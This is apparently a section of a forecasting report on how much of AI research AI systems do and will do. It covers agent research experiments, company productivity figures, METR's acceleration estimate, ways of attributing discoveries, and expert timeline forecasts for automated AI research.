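The weak-to-strong problem suited agents unusually well because a single number measured success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions without such a measure, taken from two NeurIPS submissions that had not yet been published. The main question of one was whether engineers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The main question of the other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tables of data is becoming less accurate. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

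They rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the one on personality traits received a 2 and the one on the detector a 1. The agents read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help, so the engineering was not the problem. Their initial hypotheses were also reasonable, and the authors said these resembled their own early ideas.

When those hypotheses ran into difficulty, the agents rejected them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and then looked for something easier to claim. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on the detector ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then stopped looking with 110 hours left and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the required kind could exist. One reviewer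 called this conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents also made poor use of good criticism. They sent drafts to automated reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human experts. But the agents responded to serious objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until they claimed very little. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw most of the same failures, although that agent spent its budget too quickly.

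Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The original teams had worked for months and used far more computing power, though Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since the agents did not use the time they had. Some of the lead researchers are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. They acknowledge this and have published the reviews and many of the logs. Before the experiment, they surveyed twelve collaborators, whose median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept", so the rejections were not very surprising.

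The experiment did not include Anthropic's best model at the time, and both companies have since released stronger models. The limited evidence on the newer models supports the same conclusion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days. In September 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Fable 5.1 to be "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

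### From small models to large ones

Nearly all these experiments use small models because agents need to run many trials without using much compute. To belong on a top-ten list, an advance usually has to work on large models too.

The best evidence that an agent's method can do this comes from work on choosing training data. In *AutoData* (2026), an agent wrote rules for selecting documents, trained a small model on the documents each rule picked, and used the result to improve the rule. After a few hundred rounds, it had found rules that beat those designed by people and also worked on models of several larger sizes. This is a promising area for agents because Patel and Han found that better data has improved training more than better model designs. *AutoData* suggests that the rules could help in much bigger training runs, but this is weaker evidence than a leading company using one.

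Chan, Winter and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on whether results from small experiments hold at larger scales. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but a cheap experiment may reveal little about what works at the largest scales. If the main problem is cost, companies can pay for larger tests of the agents' best ideas. Those tests would still miss any idea that agents had already discarded because, like the transformer, it showed only a modest gain on small models.

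### Improving a score or opening a new line of work

These experiments show that AI systems can improve a given score, sometimes far beyond what people managed in the same study. The most important advances also include problems and approaches that other researchers then take up. The forecast depends heavily on whether being good at improving scores will lead AI systems to come up with such problems and approaches.

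One reason to think it will is that many major advances first appeared as better scores. This is arguably true of seven of the ten on the panel's list for 2017–2024. The transformer and mixture of experts improved scores on translation, pretraining on language tests, diffusion models on image quality, AlphaFold 2 on protein shapes, and chain of thought and reasoning models on mathematics. An agent that tried any of these ideas would have seen its score improve and had a reason to continue. The exceptions are scaling laws, few-shot prompting and learning from human feedback, which is useful when there is no good automatic score.

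Anthropic makes a related argument from how AI research usually proceeds. Ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which is work that agents do well. This matters even for a list of only the most important advances, because the list has ten places, and if only two or three great ideas arrive in six years, more incremental work will fill the rest.

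Agents may also be able to make up for weak judgement by running many experiments. Anthropic suggests that if experiments are cheap enough, agents can find by brute force what an excellent researcher would have found by intuition. A model that predicts which ideas will work, like the one Wen, Si and colleagues trained, could reduce the number of experiments needed. The proofs of 2026 show that AI systems can come up with new ideas for hard but clearly stated problems.

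The main objection is that the best route to a great advance often includes a period of worse scores. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed diffusion models in 2015, but for several years another type of image generator produced much better pictures. An agent trying to raise image quality in 2017 would have had good reason to improve that other type. People kept working on diffusion because they found it interesting or thought it had potential, and in 2020 it caught up.

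Current agents seem poorly suited to this kind of persistence. The weak-to-strong agents drifted towards the same few ideas when left alone, the *Athanor* agents lacked variety, the architecture agent tended to make small changes, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on their most ambitious hypotheses within hours. These tests differ so much that a flaw in any one of them is unlikely to explain the pattern.

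Part of the problem looks fixable. A sentence or two of vague direction was enough to keep the weak-to-strong agents working on different ideas, and a company could easily give each of a thousand agents a different starting point. Teaching an agent when to persist with a failing idea looks harder, because the training would need examples in which persistence led to success, and those may take years to collect.

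A company would also have to recognise the valuable result among thousands of others. The weak-to-strong agents could use feedback from a server to identify the best method, but no server can measure whether a method will start a new field. The automated reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment never received a good paper, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised one. People could look for the valuable results themselves, but they would need to find the time.

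The experiments suggest that some of the data filters, training recipes and network components that AI systems find before 2030 could reach the lower half of a top-ten list. There is little evidence yet that an AI system will start a new line of research, but only a handful of experiments have tested this and the models improve every few months. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and newer models. It would be even more useful to count how many of the methods that agents have already proposed are used by other teams a year later.

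## What AI companies report about their own research

These experiments give agents small problems under controlled conditions. Inside the companies that build the strongest models, agents work on real research every day, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures about that work. Most measure the task share, and a few measure how fast the research is moving. None measures the discovery share, so a forecaster has to work out what they imply about it.

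### Code, agent hours and supervision

| What the company measured | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% | May 2026 |
| Anthropic: code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times as much | April–June 2026 |
| Anthropic: work completed with only high-level human supervision | From 1% to 26% | March to August 2026 |
| Anthropic: researchers' own estimate of their output with Claude, compared with no AI (median) | About 4 times as much | March 2026 |
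| OpenAI: agent working time for each day of human work | 3.1 days | Mid-August 2026 |
| OpenAI: successful tasks of four to eight hours in which a person stepped in | Over half | Six months to summer 2026 |

The first figure, 80%, is the share of lines of code merged into production at Anthropic that the company could trace to Claude. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers 80% cautious because its tracing misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include files generated by other software. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. That higher figure is probably closer to Claude's share of research code, since much of the code for an experiment never reaches production, but it is an executive's estimate.

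The supervision figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which also covers how well people oversee the agents and how the company divides its computing power. Of all the figures, this one is closest to the strict rule, under which an AI system does everything after a general instruction. The rise from 1% to 26% in five months is very fast, but a percentage of work depends on whether the work is counted in tasks or hours. If a team finishes 74 one-hour tasks under close direction and 26 ten-hour tasks with hardly any, the lightly supervised work is 26% of the tasks but 78% of the hours. The figure also doesn't measure the share of discoveries, because the lightly supervised tasks could all be routine.

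OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares how long agents run with how long people work. The agents' total was below the human total until June 2026, but by mid-August it was 3.1 times as high. Kahn's Fortune article, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), included the summary that agents do three days of work for every one that human researchers do. The measurement doesn't show this, because it compares hours rather than output. An agent might spend an hour on something a person would finish in ten minutes, or the reverse. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully treats 3.1 as the amount of work that OpenAI hands to agents.

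For the human side of the ratio, OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A ratio for the scientists alone could be quite different.

Observers draw opposite conclusions from the same facts about where research is heading. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, says some see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. A task share of 80% or 90% fits either view, because compilers took over most of the work of translating programmers' instructions into machine code decades ago and people still credit programmers with the programs.

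### Why a high task share can go with any number of discoveries

The task share and the discovery share are only loosely connected. Suppose two companies each produce ten advances, and every advance takes 100 tasks, exactly one of which is having the decisive idea. At both companies, AI systems do 90 of the 100 tasks for each advance, so the task share is 90%.

At the first company, people come up with the ideas for all ten advances and do nine other tasks per advance, such as approving budgets and checking results. At the second company, agents come up with the ideas for eight of the ten advances, and people do one more routine task for each of those eight.

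| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI systems did | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Decisive ideas from AI systems | 0 | 8 |
| Count under the strict rule | 0 | 0 |
| Count under the middle rule | 0 | 8 |
| Count under the lenient rule, if each advance would have come much later without AI | 10 | 10 |

Swapping eight tasks out of 1,000 moves the count under the middle rule from zero to eight.

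The two shares probably rise together to some extent. An agent that runs 900 experiments has 900 chances to notice something odd, as the agent that found the ART repeats did while reading raw DNA. But easier experiments also help people test more of their own ideas. Anthropic describes a large increase in new ideas and projects among employees who work with its models, far more than the company can pursue. If people supply most of these extra ideas, AI's task share could rise alongside many more advances without any change in who thinks of them.

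### Who chooses the direction

To find out which parts of research its agents do, OpenAI sorted the tokens they produced (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) into six phases that Epoch AI had defined: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every kind of activity grew between January and August 2026, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total.

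The share of tokens that agents spend on ideas is weaker evidence of their contribution than it looks, because an idea takes very little text. "Train on texts the model has just begun to predict better" is about ten words long, but testing it might take thousands of lines of code. An agent could come up with every important idea in a company and still spend almost all its tokens on other work.

More usefully, OpenAI states directly that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. Most of its work therefore can't meet the strict rule. That work could still meet the middle rule, because a person who picks the best of twenty suggestions from an agent is judging ideas without having come up with them.

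An Anthropic employee said more bluntly, in an internal discussion that the company published, that "humans have ideas" and models implement and test them about ten times faster than before. This is one person's impression from the spring of 2026, and the company selected the quotation, but other evidence from Anthropic fits it. In the company's test of research judgement, Claude often improved on a researcher's bad decision, but in a companion set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic has found a similar division of labour among users of its coding agent in general. In a typical session, people make most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it.

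Credit is hard to assign when a person decides what to do and an AI decides how, because in machine learning a new way of doing something is often the advance. If a researcher asks for cheaper training and Claude decides how to achieve it, a survey of this kind would record the planning as human and the execution as Claude's, but under the middle rule Claude would get credit for the discovery. Anthropic reports that in engineering its staff now supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. A company could therefore truthfully say that people set the direction even if it owed several of its advances to AI.

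### How much faster the work is going

Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people across its research teams. They estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with how much they would have without any AI. The company expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

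An earlier survey was much worse. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied on a survey of only 16 people in its February 2026 risk report to judge how far its models could automate research. METR (2026) concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing could have influenced the answers. Surveying 130 people fixes the small sample but not the tendency to overestimate.

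Speeding up researchers also doesn't speed up research equally, since experiments still need computing power. Anthropic estimated that its staff would need roughly ten times the speed-up it was observing for overall progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as about a fortyfold speed-up of researchers' labour. It expresses strong scepticism about that figure and offers a guess that fivefold would be enough. These estimates differ by a factor of eight, so even a perfect staff survey would leave a wide range of estimates for the pace of research.

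The eightfold rise in merged code has a similar problem. A discussion of an essay by Thomas Kwa of METR gives the example of a researcher who spends half the working day on code and half on other work, and needs both in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend the whole day on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. Since the amount of code rose eightfold, either the proportions have changed or much of the new code is for things that were not worth writing before. Redwood Research made the second point in October 2025, guessing that even when AI writes 90% of the code, engineers may be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. Anthropic agrees that eightfold almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

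By August 2026, Anthropic was estimating the overall effect directly. Its public risk report that month called the speed-up from AI significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which had access to the private version, used one of the company's leading indicators to calculate that research was moving 1.97 times as fast. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

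The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who believes that Anthropic has crossed it.

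The incentives to exaggerate or play down AI's part in a discovery also apply to these figures, and a company can avoid awkward questions by reporting a figure just under a safety threshold. Anthropic published its 80% figure and its "not yet by a factor of 2" three months apart, and each suited the purpose it was published for. Both may be accurate, but this is a good reason to prefer estimates from outside the company.

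### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best outside estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

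METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. That lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

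AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not limit the claim to well-specified tasks, as METR did. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that nobody knows how well it applies to messier work. Finding a new research direction is hardly a well-specified task.

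METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses, very tentatively, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect information that could help other developers. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the question.

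METR's two central guesses allow a rough test of the lenient rule, which credits AI with an advance that would otherwise have come at least six months later. If Anthropic moves at twice its old pace and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, without AI it would move at 1.2 times its old pace. Nine months of work at the current pace would then take 9 × 2/1.2 = 15 months, which is six months longer. Once a speed-up of this size has lasted nine months, an average advance at the company would meet the lenient rule even if people came up with every idea. This assumes that AI speeds up all research equally, which it probably doesn't. Still, the calculation shows how easily the lenient count could approach ten, though the middle count could be almost any number.

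### The pretraining-loss record

Pretraining loss measures progress differently, because it evaluates the model before any later training. At each position in a text, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −log(p), so better predictions give a lower loss. Perplexity is the same measurement without the logarithm. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely options, and a loss of 1.39 in natural logarithms.

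In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The record goes back to GPT-3.5 and uses OpenAI's own code as the test text. METR used it to calculate that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. If METR's figures use natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%.

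Steady growth in compute would have produced the opposite pattern. At the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers, three tenfold increases in compute would reduce an avoidable loss of 1.00 to 0.81, then 0.66, then 0.53. Each increase takes ten times as much compute as the last but reduces the loss by less (0.19, then 0.15, then 0.13). For the curve to bend downwards instead, OpenAI must have increased its compute much faster than before, found better data or methods, or both. METR's finding that compute doesn't explain the acceleration applies to Anthropic, so it can't rule out faster compute growth at OpenAI.

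Even if new methods explain most of the fall, we can't tell from the curve how many there were. Suppose they lowered the loss by 0.12 in a year. That could be one method worth 0.12, which would be a strong candidate for the top-ten list, or twelve worth 0.01 each, possibly none of which would get in. Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes supplied most of the gain in the history they reconstructed, which is evidence for a small number of large methods. But automated researchers are better at finding small improvements, so if they did contribute, the recent gains may be spread more evenly than the old ones.

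The curve also leaves out a large part of the field. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. The reasoning models of 2024, which are on the panel's list for 2017–2024, improved because of reinforcement learning, so they would have barely affected a loss curve. An equally important advance in 2026 could also fail to show up on the curve.

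Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki's. Companies rarely release such data, and these two did so for a debate about slowing down AI development. The curves are useful in that debate because anyone can measure progress against them without knowing its cause, but deciding who discovered what requires knowing the cause.

OpenAI gave one hint about the cause in its post, where it wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. If OpenAI believed its AI systems had already invented the methods behind the 2026 fall, it would probably have said so, since the claim would have been impressive and hard to refute. Most likely, OpenAI made at least one major pretraining advance in 2025 or 2026 and hasn't published it, and people had the main ideas while agents did much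 of the testing. All of this is uncertain, especially how people and agents divided the work.

### What companies could measure instead

Chan and colleagues propose measures for tracking the automation of AI research. They designed these measures mainly to follow the pace of progress and the quality of oversight, so most are only indirectly relevant to the discovery share.

| Proposed measure | What it could reveal about the discovery share |
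|---|---|
| Tests of AI systems on research tasks | What AI systems could discover, but not what they have discovered |
| Randomised trials comparing people and AI systems | Whether AI systems have better ideas, if the trials include choosing ideas |
| Staff surveys of productivity | Very little |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Who decides which ideas get a large training run |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people still spend time on finding ideas |
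| Number of researchers | Very little, unless it falls while advances continue |
| Capital's share of research spending | Very little, because computing power is expensive whoever has the ideas |

Two of these proposals stand out. The first is that companies track how researchers allocate their time, and Chan and colleagues suggest building software for this. If researchers stopped spending time on new ideas and new ideas kept arriving, agents would have to be supplying them. The second, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, bears on the last of the six steps in a discovery, seeing that a result matters. People did that step in the worked example of the invented training method. Companies have started to adopt some of the proposals. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026) covers where researchers allocate their time and compares spending on agents with the cost of human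 labour.

Neither measure records who had an idea. A company could record this by listing the changes in each new model. OpenAI describes its research as a process that ends when staff integrate "winning ideas into a core training run", so the changes integrated at that step are a natural total for calculating AI's share. For each change, the company would note the earliest dated record of the idea, whether a person or an agent wrote that record, and roughly how much compute the change saves.

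Suppose a new model contains 40 changes, and agents proposed 22 of them, or 55%. If the 40 changes together improve the model as much as five doublings of compute would, and the agents' 22 account for one of those doublings, the agents' share of the gain is 20%. A forecaster would want both numbers, but the share of the gain is a better guide to AI's share of the ten most important advances, because most of the 40 changes would be far too small to qualify.

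Companies would not want rivals to see such a list. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect sensitive measures in confidence and publish totals for the whole industry. A statement that agents had proposed a fifth of the industry's gains last year, for example, would not reveal any company's methods. Someone independent would still have to check the records, because each company decides what goes into its own list. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could pick a few changes at random and search the logs and messages to find which person or agent first suggested each one.

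## Forecasts of when AI systems will do AI research, and the forecasters' record

The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI show AI systems doing much of the work, while people apparently still have most of the ideas. Once the judges choose an attribution rule, the count depends mainly on when, or whether, that changes. In the earlier illustration, AI systems discover none of the advances before the change and nine in ten afterwards, so a change at the start of 2027 gives an expected count of 6, and each year of delay lowers it by 1.5.

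The date matters even more if automated research is also faster. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the change comes at the start of 2029 and the field then moves three times as fast. The four years before the change contain four years of progress at the old pace, and the two years after it contain six. If the ten important advances are spread evenly over progress instead of over time, six of them come in 2029 and 2030, and AI systems discover 5.4 of those six. Without the speed-up, AI systems would discover 3 of the ten.

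Few forecasters have tried to predict when AI systems will start to supply the decisive ideas. Most have predicted related milestones, such as when AI systems will be able to replace a company's researchers or finish a project that takes months.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI systems better than top experts at virtually all tasks will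 exist before 2028.

A company with such a system might still employ people and use their ideas. But AI systems doing research without people would need good ideas of their own to be worth more than the best human researchers, so the milestone is a reasonable proxy for the change this report is trying to forecast.

Three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November.

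They then converted the new estimate into a date in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of the recent improvement in research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its work runs with little supervision gives late 2027, and extending staff estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs in which the multiplier reaches 1.7 in November 2026, has a median of February 2027. The median is later if the runs must also match a multiplier of only 1.2 in May.

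Most of the methods rely on METR's estimate for one company or on that company's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. METR's estimate has a wide range, and an error in it would move several of the dates at once. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and say their modelling may contain mistakes, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a slightly later date. His *Automating AI Research* gives a 60% or higher chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028. He expects someone to demonstrate this on a smaller model first, within a year or two.

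Clark's milestone is a weaker guide to the discovery share. He doubts that AI systems can yet invent radical new ideas, and finds it mildly discouraging that, ten years after the Go program AlphaGo played "Move 37", nothing has replaced that move as an example of machine insight. But he thinks AI systems could still build their own successors, more slowly, by scaling up known methods and fixing what breaks. If he is right on both points, AI research could run without people in 2028 and still produce few ideas that would rank among the main advances.

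Chan, Winter and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that some tentative extrapolations point to a similar date, with AI systems automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. The extrapolations use METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

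The result depends on which of these rates continues. Clark gives Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. At the newer rate, that horizon would double nine times in 27 months, reaching about 6,100 hours, or three years of full-time work, by May 2028. At the older rate, it would reach about 174 hours by then, or roughly one month of full-time work.

AI systems with longer horizons also may not be able to automate research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the method has "huge weaknesses" even for predicting when AI will automate coding. Nobody knows how long a horizon automated coding would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. METR also has to define each task before it can time anyone on it, so the trend provides little evidence of how well AI systems can choose what to work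 on.

Companies have set targets as well. OpenAI wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and, as CSET reports, a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Google DeepMind has said only that alignment research should be automated "when feasible". Targets are weaker evidence than forecasts, because a company may choose an ambitious target to motivate staff or impress investors.

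### What the expert panel expects

Larger and more varied groups have expected much slower progress. For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and members of the public. It also surveys superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters selected for high accuracy in past tournaments.

The panel's fourth survey, in November and December 2025, was about AI research and development. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The median expert also expected the value of the top AI companies to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million per employee by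 the end of 2030.

A company that could replace its researchers with software would probably gain far more than 40% in value per employee. So the typical expert does not seem to have expected full automation by 2030, although this is an inference from a question about something else.

The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

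These dates are more than twenty years later than the AI Futures Project's, but the milestone is harder to reach than automated AI research. The panel's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it happens on computers, has many clear measures of success and is the work AI companies know best. The panel gave much earlier dates for a milestone closer to research engineering, completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

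### METR's pilot study

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute studied a more relevant question, whether automated research would make AI progress much faster. They asked ten superforecasters and eight people with experience of AI research or of forecasting AI how likely it was that, before 2029, some two-year period would contain as much progress as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

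METR measured progress by effective compute, which accounts for both more training compute and better methods. The increase in effective compute between an old model and a newer, more capable one is how many times the old model's compute engineers would have needed to match the newer model with the old methods. This assumes they first spent about three months adapting those methods to the larger scale. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its methods needed half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute increased by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4.

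Very different models are hard to compare this way because the usual measure, how well a model predicts text, misses improvements from later training. METR therefore told the forecasters to imagine a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value.

The median answer was 20% among the AI forecasting experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought that a sharp acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely, and that improvements after the initial training were the most likely source of a speed-up.

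METR then asked for new estimates under several assumptions about what AI systems could do. When the forecasters assumed that AI systems would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, and the experts' from 20% to 20.5%. Assuming that AI systems would beat people on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, changed neither group's estimates much, since many members already expected this by 2027. When asked to assume that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

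The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. For every event, the superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap did not close. The experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI. The superforecasters were split on this, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

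The 18 participants' forecasts sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so the exact medians mean little. Only five of the eight experts had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning. METR later found that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast, but this doesn't settle the question either, because the finding is based on benchmark scores rather than effective compute.

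Both groups gave only about a one-in-five chance of a threefold acceleration, even with AI systems that were better than people at month-long projects. This is the most useful result for forecasting the discovery share, because it means that expecting such systems is not enough reason to assume that the advances of 2029 and 2030 will far outnumber those of earlier years. But the question was about pace, and AI systems could supply most of the ideas without tripling the pace if companies used them in place of people.

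### Why forecasters disagree

CSET's January 2026 workshop report traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how automation works. It describes four models, which imply very different counts of discoveries.

| CSET's model | What happens to AI research | Likely discovery share under the middle rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI systems automate more and more of the work, and each improvement helps them automate the rest | High once they supply the ideas |
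| Fizzle | Automation keeps spreading, but AI capabilities level off early | Possibly high, because the list has ten places even if progress is slow |
| Amdahl's law | AI systems automate coding and experiments but cannot devise whole research programmes | Low |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that only people can make | Low or moderate, even if progress is very fast |

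People who expect early automation usually have the explosion model in mind. They argue that AI systems have kept moving on to longer and harder tasks, and that faster research will soon remove the remaining obstacles. Clark adds that investors are putting enormous sums into companies that aim to automate AI research. One of METR's forecasters called superhuman coding "essentially the baseline scenario at this point".

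Those who expect people to remain central point out that the tasks AI systems have mastered are unusual in being easy to describe and check. Rapid progress on these tasks may only mean that the field sooner reaches tasks that are hard to describe and check. Another of METR's forecasters wrote that "novelty and open-ended planning seem important" for speeding up AI research a lot, and that RE-Bench does not seem to capture these skills well. On the expanding-pie view, researchers would respond to automation as programmers responded to better tools, by taking on problems they couldn't tackle before. They could then keep supplying the main ideas through 2029 even if AI systems did nearly all of today's research tasks.

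Chan, Winter and colleagues also note two practical reasons for delay: a large training run can take three months or more, and the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. These obstacles would slow everyone's research, so they affect its pace more than they affect who has the ideas.

CSET found that new evidence may not settle the argument, because each side can explain away results that seem to favour the other. When AI systems struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, some people at the workshop could conclude that the systems lacked basic general intelligence, while others could blame a software problem that better tools would soon fix. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), treats a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as plausible before 2030.

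One indicator CSET proposes is the fraction of improvements for which an AI system would deserve to be first author. This would help settle the question, since it is close to the discovery share itself and a company could track it every month. But CSET warns that signs of progress on the hardest parts of research may appear only shortly before full automation, in which case a low figure in 2027 would be weak evidence about 2029.

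### How accurate the forecasts have been

The arguments are hard to settle, so it makes sense to ask which forecasters have been right so far. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

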